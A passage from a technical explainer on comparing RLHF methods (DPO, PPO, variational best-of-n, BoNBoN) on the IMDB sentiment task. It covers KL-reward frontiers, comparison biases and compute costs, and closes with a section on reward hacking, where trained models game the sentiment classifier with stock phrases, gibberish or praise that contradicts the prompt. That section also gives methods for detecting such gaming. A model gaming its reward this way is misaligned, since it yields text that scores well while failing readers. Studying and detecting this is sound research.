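Two methods rarely end at the same KL, so step 5 usually means drawing a straight line between neighbouring points. This is legitimate because a user could reach every point on the line by choosing randomly between the two models. Suppose one model has an average reward of 0.88 at 1 nat and another has 0.94 at 2 nats. Picking one of them with equal probability for each prompt gives an average reward of 0.91. The KL is at most 1.5 nats, because the KL of a mixture never exceeds the average KL of its parts.

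The error bars have to cover both the sampling of continuations and the variation between training seeds. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 512 continuations has a standard error of about 0.009. Sampling more continuations reduces this error, but reducing the uncertainty from seeds requires more training runs. Reward also rises by 0.06 per nat between the two models above, so a KL estimate that is wrong by 0.2 nats shifts the reward comparison by 0.012. Since all methods use the same prompts, subtracting their rewards prompt by prompt removes the noise caused by some prompts being easier than others.

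### What distorts a comparison

**Selecting the best checkpoints** favours the method that has more of them. Suppose all of a method's checkpoints are equally good and their measured rewards have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. On average, the best of 5 checkpoints will look about 0.012 better than it is, and the best of 20 about 0.019. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, which makes this bias smaller but doesn't remove it. Choosing checkpoints on one set of prompts and reporting their rewards on another removes the bias.

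**Unequal tuning** is harder to see in a plot. A new method's inventors usually know how to set it up well and may run the older methods with default settings. The papers that introduced DPO, EXO, BoNBoN and variational best-of-n each put their own method ahead of the trained alternatives. Each claim may be true of its own experiments, but they can't all hold as a general ranking. A fair comparison gives each method the same number of tuning runs, or the same computing time, and reports how much each one used.

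A method that makes more classifier calls gets more information about the reward. DPO might learn from four scored texts per prompt while PPO scores new ones throughout training. PPO's curve could then be better because of the additional scores. A researcher can either give every method the same number of calls or count the extra calls as a disadvantage and report them.

**Curves that don't overlap in KL** can't show which method has the better frontier. Suppose method A has points between 0.1 and 1 nat, and method B has points only above 3 nats, starting at a reward of 0.97. The reference policy has a reward of 0.50 at zero KL, so mixing it with B's first model gives a reward of at least 0.66 at 1 nat. This is only a lower bound for B. A run of B with a stronger KL penalty might do much better there, but someone would have to train it to find out.

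### Variational best-of-n and BoNBoN

Variational best-of-n (vBoN) trains a model to write in one attempt what best-of-n would pick from n attempts. Let F(y) be the chance that a random continuation from the reference policy scores lower than y. Training minimises the KL divergence from the model to the best-of-n distribution. Amini and colleagues show that minus this divergence is never less than

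(n − 1) · E[ log F(y) ] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

so a model can also train on this simpler expression, which gave very similar results. It has the form of the usual objective J, with log F as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). A text that beats 99% of the reference policy's continuations has a reward of −0.01, one that beats half has −0.69, and one that beats 1% has −4.6. PPO does the optimisation. To estimate F, the researchers draw 200 continuations for each prompt and count how many score lower than y. Raising n changes only a number in the formula and requires no further samples.

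BoNBoN, by Gui and colleagues, aims at the same distribution without reinforcement learning. It draws n continuations per prompt and keeps the best and the worst. Under best-of-n, the difference between their log ratios averages (n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), which is 1 nat for n = 2 and 18.15 nats for n = 8. The main part of the loss is the squared distance from this average, so training has a finite target and no β to choose. Alone, this part has the same weakness as DPO, because a model can meet the target while lowering the probability of both texts. In the researchers' tests, the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. BoNBoN therefore adds supervised training on the best text, weighted so that both parts contribute about equally.

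### The film-review comparison

Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 with four methods, using the classifier's probability of positive sentiment as the reward. They varied n for vBoN and BoNBoN and β for DPO and PPO, and ran two or three seeds at each setting. The table lists the Pareto shares of all four methods, including those given earlier for DPO and PPO.

| Method | Runs | Share of front, win rate | Share of front, average reward |
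|---|---|---|---|
| vBoN | 33 | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 33 | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 32 | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 33 | 4% | 7% |

DPO is far ahead of PPO in one column and far behind in the other, although the models and their KL values are the same in both. The ranking reverses because of how each measure treats differences between favourable reviews. The invented example below compares two trained models with equal KL. The probability of positive sentiment is 0.02 for a hostile review, 0.98 for a favourable one and 0.999 for an ecstatic one. Ties count as half a win.

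| | Reference policy | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 50% | 6% | 1% |
| Favourable | 40% | 50% | 79% |
| Ecstatic | 10% | 44% | 20% |
| KL (nats) | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Win rate | 50% | 78% | 75% |
| Average probability | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Model A wins more often because its ecstatic reviews beat Model B's favourable ones, however small the difference in score. Model B has the higher average because it writes fewer hostile reviews, each of which scores almost a full point below a positive one. DPO should tend towards A, since its labels record only which text scored higher. PPO trained on the probability itself should tend towards B, since going from 0.98 to 0.999 adds almost nothing to the reward. The researchers also suggest that DPO's pairwise loss could explain its pattern.

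The reward in vBoN may combine both tendencies, because it still rises a little between the 90th and 99th percentiles but drops steeply for the lowest-ranked texts. That would fit vBoN's 50% share in both plots.

These percentages are less precise than they look, because they could come from as few as 24 points on the first front (12, 10, 1 and 1) and 30 on the second (15, 3, 10 and 2). PPO's 4% could therefore be a single model. A method's share also depends on how many of its runs fall in the useful range. If two methods had identical curves, but one had ten runs in that range and the other had two, the first would hold about five-sixths of the front. The reward gap at matched KL, with an error bar, would better measure how much better one method is.

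Best-of-n has the highest curve in both plots, but Amini and colleagues plot it at the upper bound on its KL instead of at a measured value. In the plot of average reward, this can only put best-of-n too far to the right, so it would still rank first if its KL were measured. The win-rate curve also uses the formula n/(n + 1) for the win rate, so neither coordinate comes from film reviews, and the curve would look the same for any task. In the earlier example with tied rewards, the formula would put the win rate of best-of-4 about four points too high, but ties are rare with real classifier scores.

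Other differences between the methods also affect the result:

- **Training texts.** DPO learned from six reviews per prompt, while vBoN and PPO generated one per prompt in each pass and BoNBoN used two. The researchers mention this as a slight advantage for DPO. But vBoN had scores for 200 further reviews of each prompt through its estimate of F, so by classifier calls it had the advantage over DPO.
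- **PPO's settings.** PPO used the default settings of the TRLX library. Its curve may say more about those defaults than about the algorithm.
- **BoNBoN's target.** The vBoN paper prints the reciprocal of BoNBoN's target, which would be 0.055 nats instead of 18.1 for n = 8. This may be only a misprint. If the training code contained it too, the models would have had almost no reason to move, which could explain BoNBoN's few points.

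So the experiment supports vBoN as the best of the four as they ran, but it gives no overall order for DPO and PPO.

### Training cost and inference cost

A frontier plot doesn't show how much computation each point requires. The table gives the number of continuations each method needs for the 5,000 training prompts in this experiment, and the number it generates for each answer afterwards.

| Method | Scored before training | Generated per answer |
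|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | none | n |
| PPO | none | 1 |
| DPO | 30,000 | 1 |
| BoNBoN, n = 8 | 40,000 | 1 |
| BoNBoN, n = 512 | 2,560,000 | 1 |
| vBoN | 1,000,000 | 1 |

PPO and vBoN also generate and score new text throughout training. Their training loops took the same time, so vBoN's main extra computation is generating the million samples. Each sample takes little compute because the model doesn't update its weights, and the same set works for every value of n. A smaller set may be enough. With 32 samples per prompt, sampling took 10 minutes on one A100 data-centre chip, and the model trained for n = 10 remained competitive.

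Whether vBoN or best-of-n takes less compute depends on how many answers the model will write. Best-of-16 generates 15 more continuations per answer than a trained model, so after about 67,000 answers the extra continuations add up to the million samples that vBoN needs in advance. If vBoN uses 32 samples per prompt, the number falls to about 11,000 answers. Counting vBoN's weight updates would raise both figures. For a few thousand answers, best-of-16 may therefore take less compute as well as have the better frontier, but a popular chatbot would quickly pass either figure.

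The other methods also differ in the resources they need for training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview of preference learning, estimates that PPO needs four to eight times the training resources of simpler methods. DPO can reuse one set of preference pairs for every β, whereas PPO has to generate new text in each run. Tracing PPO's frontier with 32 runs therefore takes 32 times as much sampling as a single run, though someone who already knows which β to use needs only one run.

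Plots could show part of this by labelling each point with its number of continuations per answer. A second plot could limit every method to the same number. With a limit of one, best-of-n is the reference policy, so its curve, the highest in the original figure, becomes a single point at zero KL.

### Summarisation and dialogue

After IMDB, researchers usually test the methods on summarising Reddit posts and answering users in dialogue. If the ranking of the methods on IMDB holds generally, it should reappear on those tasks.

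In the DPO paper, DPO's advantage over PPO on IMDB carried over at least to summarisation. At their best sampling temperatures, DPO won about 61% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 57%. For dialogue, the only available PPO model came from another source and did no better than its base model, so the paper used best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO. DPO performed about as well as best-of-128.

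The vBoN paper's results on Reddit posts agree with its film-review results about best-of-n and vBoN. On the Reddit posts, best-of-100 had the highest win rate and average reward at all four temperatures that Amini and colleagues tried, and vBoN came closest to it. vBoN was clearly ahead of PPO at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5. At 0.75 and 1, vBoN and PPO were about equal, while DPO and BoNBoN fell far behind. PPO would therefore rank well above DPO in a test run only at a temperature of 1, but the difference might look small in one run only at 0.25.

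The vBoN–PPO comparison is limited because it uses one setting for each method rather than a frontier. The researchers paired n = 100 with β = 0.05 and called the two equivalent, but by their formula that β corresponds to n = 21. The rewards are also on different scales, so neither value guarantees a similar KL. PPO may have had a stronger penalty and stayed closer to the reference policy.

BoNBoN lost to DPO in the vBoN paper, but Gui and colleagues, who invented BoNBoN, found that it had a much better trade-off between win rate and KL than DPO or IPO on the same two types of task. When DPO and IPO reached similar win rates, their responses became up to almost twice as long. The estimated KL didn't reflect these changes in length, so two models with the same KL could still produce obviously different responses. Gui and colleagues didn't include a PPO baseline or test the film-review task.

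### DPO against PPO in larger comparisons

Two studies that report both algorithms on both tasks disagree about which is better. Ji and colleagues, in their paper on EXO, used GPT-4 to compare each model's output with the starting model's. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) used a 7-billion-parameter reward model for the same kind of comparison in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, an industry study presented at the EMNLP conference.

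| Study | Task | DPO win rate | PPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, DPO on existing pairs | Summarisation | 57% | 77% |
| | Dialogue | 58% | 66.5% |
| Ji and colleagues, DPO on new, scored samples | Summarisation | 70% | 77% |
| | Dialogue | 75.5% | 66.5% |
| Spangher and colleagues | Summarisation | 69% | 58% |
| | Dialogue | 69% | 59% |

The EMNLP study is valuable because it gave every algorithm the same tuning budget. For each algorithm, Spangher and colleagues consulted its inventors, chose three settings, and tried three values of each. The whole project took more than 3,500 training runs. DPO also beat PPO by 8 and 10 points on the two tasks when a smaller reward model scored the outputs.

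Several details limit how far this result applies to the film-review ranking. The study's version of DPO collects new preferences during training instead of learning from a fixed set of pairs. One of its β values is 0, which would make the standard DPO loss the same for every model, so β must have a different role there. The entry called "best of N" is a model trained to copy the best samples, not best-of-n sampling. Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, so the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 5 points. The researchers estimate that their judge is right 70% of the time. Random mistakes would make the gaps look smaller, but a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer text, could create a gap. They report no KL, so DPO may have won partly by moving further from the starting model.

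EXO's results are the strongest reason not to trust a method's first ranking. Ji and colleagues found it better than DPO and PPO on film reviews, summarisation and dialogue. In the EMNLP study by Spangher and colleagues, the algorithm called EXO won only 43% to 51% of comparisons with the untrained model, and DPO and PPO both beat it on every measure. However, they describe EXO as using a separate distribution to anchor the model, which is not how the original paper presents it, so the two implementations may not match.

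The source of the training texts could explain much of the disagreement over DPO. Ji and colleagues raised DPO's win rate by 13 points on summarisation and 17.5 on dialogue by replacing existing pairs with new samples from the starting model, scored by a reward model. Gui and colleagues also found that DPO and IPO did better with samples from the model being trained than with the original datasets. The IMDB task always gives DPO this advantage, since its pairs come from the reference policy and a classifier labels them without noise. Existing dialogue and summary datasets often contain text from other models, so a good result for DPO on film reviews may be weak evidence of how it will do with such data.

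*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) illustrates the risk with a three-answer example. The preference data rank answer 1 above answer 2, and the reference policy never writes answer 3. A model that writes answer 1 10% of the time and answer 3 90% of the time can still minimise the DPO loss, because it never writes answer 2. PPO can't produce this model, because its KL penalty for answer 3 is infinite. Real language models give almost every text some probability, so the actual penalty would be large but finite.

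More recent overviews mostly favour PPO, but they draw on earlier studies, so treating them as additional evidence would count some of the same experiments twice. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* summarises earlier work as showing that PPO is better when carefully tuned and that DPO can match it with good preference data. It also argues that data quality matters more than the choice of algorithm. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) says that reinforcement learning has greater potential than DPO, citing the paper with the three-answer example.

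Theory doesn't establish a general winner either. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that DPO and RLHF have different optimal policies when a condition behind their usual equivalence fails. The proof takes the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty and shows that widening its margin slightly lowers the DPO loss. In such cases, more training or better tuning wouldn't bring the two curves together.

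The choice of base model can also reverse which method ranks higher. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports dialogue win rates for DPO and for training directly on a reward, with Qwen and Gemma models. The win rates are measured against the original chat model from the same family and exclude ties.

| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 79.0% | 50.1% |
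| Supervised, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Supervised, then direct reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |

DPO's win rate is 8 points higher than direct-reward training's with Qwen and 22 points lower with Gemma. DPO improves on supervised training by a similar amount in both families, 3 points with Qwen and 4 with Gemma. The reversal comes from direct-reward training, which lowers Qwen's win rate by 5 points and raises Gemma's by 26. The paper cautions against reading these figures as head-to-head rankings, and they don't include KL divergence, which would show how far each model moved.

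## Gaming the classifier, and how to detect it

Reward hacking on this task means raising the classifier's score in ways that don't make the text a better favourable review. Training acts only on the score, but a high-scoring text may not seem positive to a reader, and one that does may still be a poor review because it doesn't fit its opening or describe the film.

### What optimised models write

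The crudest failure is the gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got by training without a KL penalty. When they added an entropy bonus, all six samples they printed contained the words "Love this ride instantly". The phrase sounds more like a product review than a novel, which is consistent with the classifier's training on Amazon reviews.

The paper also includes samples from a classifier-trained model that writes fluent English. In one passage, a character complains that someone has no backbone and begins an anecdote about a local politician. One continuation ends "I love that story. You should read it again." Another calls the politician "a real hero" in two consecutive sentences. In a tense scene from another book, a character says "I love this whole room." A reader would probably find these lines positive, but their reviewer-like enthusiasm makes little sense in the stories.

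Samples from film-review experiments have similar faults. RL4LMs models trained without a KL penalty produced reviews that recommended the film "to all" whatever the prompt, and a PITA continuation praised the acting just after the prompt had condemned it. A sentiment score does not penalize contradicting the prompt or writing the same review of every film.

### The human comparison of 2019

Ziegler and colleagues tested whether continuations with higher classifier scores satisfied readers. They compared their classifier-trained model with one whose reward model learned from 5,000 human comparisons. In each comparison, a labeller picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. Labellers were told to consider the moods of the characters and narrator, and the mood implied by events.

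The researchers took 1,024 book excerpts, generated two continuations from each model, and asked three labellers to judge them. The majority preferred the model trained on human comparisons in 77% of contexts. The choice of excerpts adds an uncertainty of only about 1.3 percentage points, but the researchers expected most of the variation to come from differences between training runs, which they had not measured.

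The human-trained model also had an advantage because its training data came from labellers at the same company as the evaluators. Its reward model could learn their habits, while the classifier-trained model was never trained on their judgements. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous" and print samples so that readers can judge for themselves.

Training on the classifier still seems to have improved the text somewhat in readers' judgment. Labellers preferred the human-trained model to the untrained one in 88% of contexts. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the two percentages imply that they would prefer the classifier-trained model to the untrained one about 69% of the time.

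Human feedback also produced a stock response. The appendix shows nine continuations from each model for the same three passages. Some form of "smile" appears in seven from the human-trained model, two from the classifier-trained model and none from the untrained model. Smiling characters suit a request for happy text, but they don't necessarily make a better story. The 77% measures positive sentiment rather than writing quality, because the labellers' task was to choose the happiest continuation.

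### Why the frontier plot can't show the problem

The online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual pattern of over-optimisation. Training seems to go well, but the improvements don't carry over to downstream evaluations because they come from parts of the reward model that don't correspond to real use.

Detecting this pattern requires two measurements, but a typical IMDB frontier has only one. The same classifier provides both the training reward and the vertical axis, so whenever it overrates a text, the error appears on the plot as success.

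For the optimal tilted policy, the classifier's curve can't turn down at all. As β falls and 1/β rises, the average of any quantity q changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward r under the current policy:

d E[q] / d(1/β) = Cov(q, r)

If q is the reward itself, the covariance is the reward's variance, which is never negative, so the average score can't fall, however bad the text becomes. If q is a reader's judgement, the covariance can become negative, and the text then gets worse for readers as its score rises. Best-of-n behaves the same way, since drawing more samples can't lower the average score of the best one.

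An invented example shows both curves. Half of the reference policy's texts are hostile reviews, which the classifier scores at log odds of −4. Another 49.9% are favourable reviews, which it scores at +4. The remaining one in 1,000 is a meaningless string that it scores at +10. Readers find only the favourable reviews positive.

| β | KL (nats) | Average log odds | Positive to readers | Meaningless strings |
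|---|---|---|---|---|
| no tilt (reference policy) | 0 | 0.01 | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 3.10 | 87.4% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 4.09 | 94.5% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 2.78 | 6.68 | 55.3% | 44.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.87 | 9.98 | 0.3% | 99.7% |

As β falls to 2, the classifier scores and the readers' judgements both improve. Below 2, the score more than doubles while the share of texts that readers find positive falls almost to zero. A frontier plot would show only the rising score, so the policy in the last row would look best. Using probability as the reward would offer some protection, because the string would then score only 0.018 more than a favourable review.

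The classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews is a poor guide to this risk. A random sample of 1,000 texts from the reference policy has a 37% chance of containing no such string, and a single mistake would barely change the measured accuracy. For their theory of best-of-n, Aminian and colleagues instead use an average of the squared error that gives large errors more weight as optimisation gets stronger. In the notation used here, it is

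β · log E[ exp( (r_true − r)²/β ) ], with texts sampled from π_ref

When β is large, the weighted mean squared error is close to the ordinary one. As β approaches zero, it approaches the largest squared error on any text that the reference policy can generate. If the classifier's score is exact on 999 texts in 1,000 and 6 points too high on the other one, the ordinary mean squared error is 0.036, but the weighted version is 0.35 at β = 10 and 22 at β = 2.

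### Separate proxy and gold rewards

A researcher can detect a fall in quality by optimising one reward, the proxy, and evaluating the result with another, the gold reward, which stands in for true quality. This design comes from Gao and colleagues' (2023) work on over-optimising reward models. Aminian and colleagues report that Gao's team studied over-optimisation as a function of KL for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, and found that it worsened as n increased. Khalaf and colleagues (2025) study the same problem in methods applied while the model generates text. They propose a variant of best-of-n called Best-of-Poisson and a way to hedge against errors in the proxy.

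Some IMDB experiments already use one reward for training and another for evaluation. In the DPO paper, one version of PPO maximised a reward model trained on labelled pairs, while the plot showed the sentiment classifier's score. If PPO had exploited errors in the reward model, the plotted score could have started to fall. Ziegler and colleagues used a similar setup when they trained reward models on simulated choices. But in both cases the classifier was the gold reward, so text it scored too highly still counted as a success.

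A version with two sentiment classifiers takes little extra work:

1. Use a small classifier trained on IMDB as the proxy. For the gold reward, take a larger one with a different architecture and different training data.
2. Score several thousand continuations from the reference policy with both classifiers and measure how strongly the scores correlate.
3. Train, tune and choose checkpoints with the proxy alone.
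4. Plot both scores against KL for the same models.

The DistilBERT and RoBERTa-large classifiers from earlier experiments could fill these roles. It is worth checking whether the gold classifier was also trained on IMDB reviews, because classifiers trained on the same data can make the same errors. Step 3 matters because picking the checkpoint with the best gold score also optimises the gold reward.

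A gold score can rise more slowly than the proxy without any gaming. Suppose the two scores are normally distributed over the reference policy's texts, with a correlation of 0.8. Texts that score 2 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy will then average only 1.6 above it on the gold score, because part of any very high score is chance error. A gold score that falls, or rises much more slowly than the correlation predicts, is stronger evidence of gaming.

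Even if both scores keep rising, the model may be exploiting an error that the classifiers share. For example, both classifiers might count "10/10" as praise even when the rest of the review is hostile.

### Why low KL is no guarantee

KL divergence measures how much a model's distribution has changed, not whether the change is an improvement. If a share s of the reference policy's texts are favourable, making every text favourable requires a KL divergence of at least ln(1/s) nats. The same minimum applies to any other feature found in a share s of those texts, such as a short phrase that the classifier overrates.

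On a hostile prompt, adding a phrase that the classifier favours can take less KL divergence than making the review favourable. In the earlier example, where one ending in 20 is favourable, making every ending favourable takes 3.0 nats. Suppose that one ending in ten contains the words "must see", and the classifier scores any text with those words as positive, including "hardly a must see". Putting the phrase in every ending takes only 2.3 nats, and most of the reviews can stay hostile.

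In a 48-token continuation, 2.3 nats is 0.048 nats per token, just under the middle of the three KL targets in the RL4LMs paper. At β = 1, using the phrase everywhere improves the training objective if it raises the average log odds by more than 2.3. A penalty strong enough to prevent this would also prevent the change of opinion, which adds more KL divergence.

Some published models have diverged far enough from the reference model to exploit much rarer features. The DPO model in the comparison of KL estimators had a divergence of 6.76 nats, which is enough for every text it generates to have a feature found in only one in 860 of the reference model's texts. The KL alone doesn't show whether the model did this.

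### A checklist

No single test covers all of these problems. Each test should also be run on the same number of texts from the reference policy, with the same prompts and sampling settings, because GPT-2 repeats itself and writes odd sentences even before alignment training.

| Test | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out classifier | Errors that only the training classifier makes | Errors that both classifiers make |
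| Perplexity under another model | Gibberish and, if unusually low, stock phrases | Fluent text that contradicts its opening |
| Distinct n-grams | Repetition within a text and across prompts | Varied text that doesn't fit its prompt |
| Empty-output rate and mean length | Stopping early or padding | Bad text of normal length |
| Blind human or model judges | Misplaced praise and contradictions | Small differences, and faults the judges overlook |

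**A held-out classifier**, the gold classifier from the previous design, can also help find examples of gaming. A researcher can sort a model's texts by how far the training classifier's score exceeds the held-out classifier's, then read the most suspicious ones at the top. If most of the top 50 contain the same phrase, deleting it and rescoring the texts will show how much of the score depends on it.

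**Perplexity under another model** has to be measured on the generated text, using a language model that had no part in the training. The RL4LMs perplexities were probably measured on real reviews. Gibberish raises perplexity and stock phrases lower it, so a histogram is more useful than the mean, which could look normal when both are present.

**Distinct n-grams** are the different sequences of n words in a set of texts, usually counted as a share of all such sequences. Leaving out punctuation, the gibberish from the unpenalised 2019 model has eight two-word sequences, of which six are different, so that text alone would score 75%. The appendix prints the text six times, and across the six copies only six of 48 sequences are different, or 12.5%. Counting within single texts would therefore miss most of the repetition. The share also falls naturally as the number of texts grows, so comparisons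 need samples of equal size.

**Empty-output rate and mean length** are easy to compute, and Zhang and colleagues report both for their film-review experiment. Of 2,048 continuations, the DPO model left two empty, and the steered model left none or one at each of the two steering strengths whose reward was closest to DPO's. The DPO continuations averaged 230 tokens, and the steered ones averaged 215 and 212 at those two strengths. Empty outputs are too rare to explain the results, but the difference in length could affect the results slightly.

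The classifier scores empty outputs like any other text, and the paper includes them in all its averages. This is better than silently dropping them, but it can reward a model for stopping immediately after a hostile prompt, as in the guided-decoding example. Scoring an empty string before training shows whether this is a risk.

The KL estimate needs the same check. In an additional experiment with Qwen2.5-14B, some continuations had no tokens, and the evaluation recorded their KL per token as zero. On a frontier plot, such texts can look like reward gained with no KL divergence. In the GPT-2 experiment, an output containing only the end-of-text token counted as one token, so the average included its KL.

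Blind judges read the texts in random order without knowing which model wrote them. They can assess sentiment separately from quality by answering three questions: whether the continuation is positive, whether it fits the opening, and which of two continuations they would rather read. If they were asked only about sentiment, a model that ignores every hostile opening could get a perfect score.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. Detecting a 55% preference with reasonable confidence takes at least 400 comparisons. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes an attempt to use OpenAI's 2019 code for music and poetry. After about 7,400 ratings and 23 rounds of training and sampling, the tuned model's samples won 93 of 210 blind comparisons. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, so the test can't show that tuning made the samples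 worse, though it suggests that tuning brought no large improvement. The paper also reports that adversarial examples easily misled the reward model.

A language model can judge more texts than people can, but the order of the options may influence its choice. In their summarisation experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the judge compare every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted each favourable answer as half a win. The same procedure would work for film reviews. The judge should not be the model that supplied the training reward.

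Human judges can be unreliable as well. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation experiments, labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and they suspect that some labellers looked for copied text because it was a quick way to check accuracy.

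Researchers also need to read samples while training is running. During the 2019 project, a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model stayed fluent but learned to write sexually explicit text, which labellers rated lowest, even when the prompt was innocent. A perplexity test could easily have missed this. The researchers were asleep and found the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop a training run, as workers at Toyota can stop the assembly line by pulling a cord.
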